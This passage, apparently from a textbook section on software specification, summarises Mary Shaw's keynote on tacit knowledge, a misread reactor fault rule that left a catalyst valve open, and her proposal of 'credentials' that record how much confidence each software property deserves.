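Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks no specification can contain everything that makes a program suitable for its use. In her conference keynote *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), she distinguishes implicit knowledge, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from tacit knowledge, which people have never recorded and may not be able to put into words. Operators at a chemical plant she visited noticed trouble by a new smell or a change in a sound as they walked around. When the company moved them to a central control room, they lost those signs, which no instrument reported.

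Her sharpest example is a chemical reactor whose computer had to respond to any fault by leaving "all controlled variables as they were". A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to let in more catalyst, the substance that drives the reaction. The engineers who wrote the rule meant that temperature and pressure should stay the same, but the programmers took it to mean the computer's own settings, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

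A formal version of the programmers' reading could have passed every check in this section, because it is unambiguous, it rejects programs that close the valve, and the code satisfies it. An Astrogator-style query might have helped if it had included "leave the catalyst valve open", in terms familiar to an engineer who knew the plant, and that engineer had read it carefully.

Implementers can also lose freedom without anyone deciding to remove it. Shaw recounts a case in which an engineer changed some data that his component collected for internal use. No specification had promised that data to other teams, but their software had come to depend on it, so the change broke their work and they complained.

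Shaw proposes to replace the single question of whether a program is correct with a record of how much confidence there is in each property that matters. She calls the record a credential. Each entry has four parts: an attribute, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. Part of her example, for a system's response time, looks like this:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Source |
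|---|---|---|---|
| latency | at most 10 ms | 90% of the time | requirement |
| latency | 8 ± 2 ms | high | benchmark |
| latency | 9 ± 5 ms | low | observation |
| latency | risky interactions | medium | human judgement |

The benchmark suggests that the system meets the requirement, but the observations, which are less credible, include times up to 14 ms. A single label such as "passed" would hide that disagreement. The record gives an engineer a reason to take better measurements in real use.

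A credential for a program that Dafny accepted without a postcondition could record that termination was proved but that nobody had checked the answers. A credential for an Astrogator program could list "the controller has an identical copy of the file" as an unconfirmed assumption. A company could also use a credential to combine a proof about one property with tests of another and an expert's opinion of a third, which is closer to how engineers decide whether to release software.

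A credential can record doubt about a property only if somebody has thought of the property. The reactor's credential might have rated "leaves controlled variables unchanged" as highly credible even though the phrase had been given the wrong meaning. Shaw does not claim to have solved this. She also says that engineers lack a catalogue comparing what each method of checking covers, costs and can establish, and that without one they have little basis for deciding how much confidence a check deserves.
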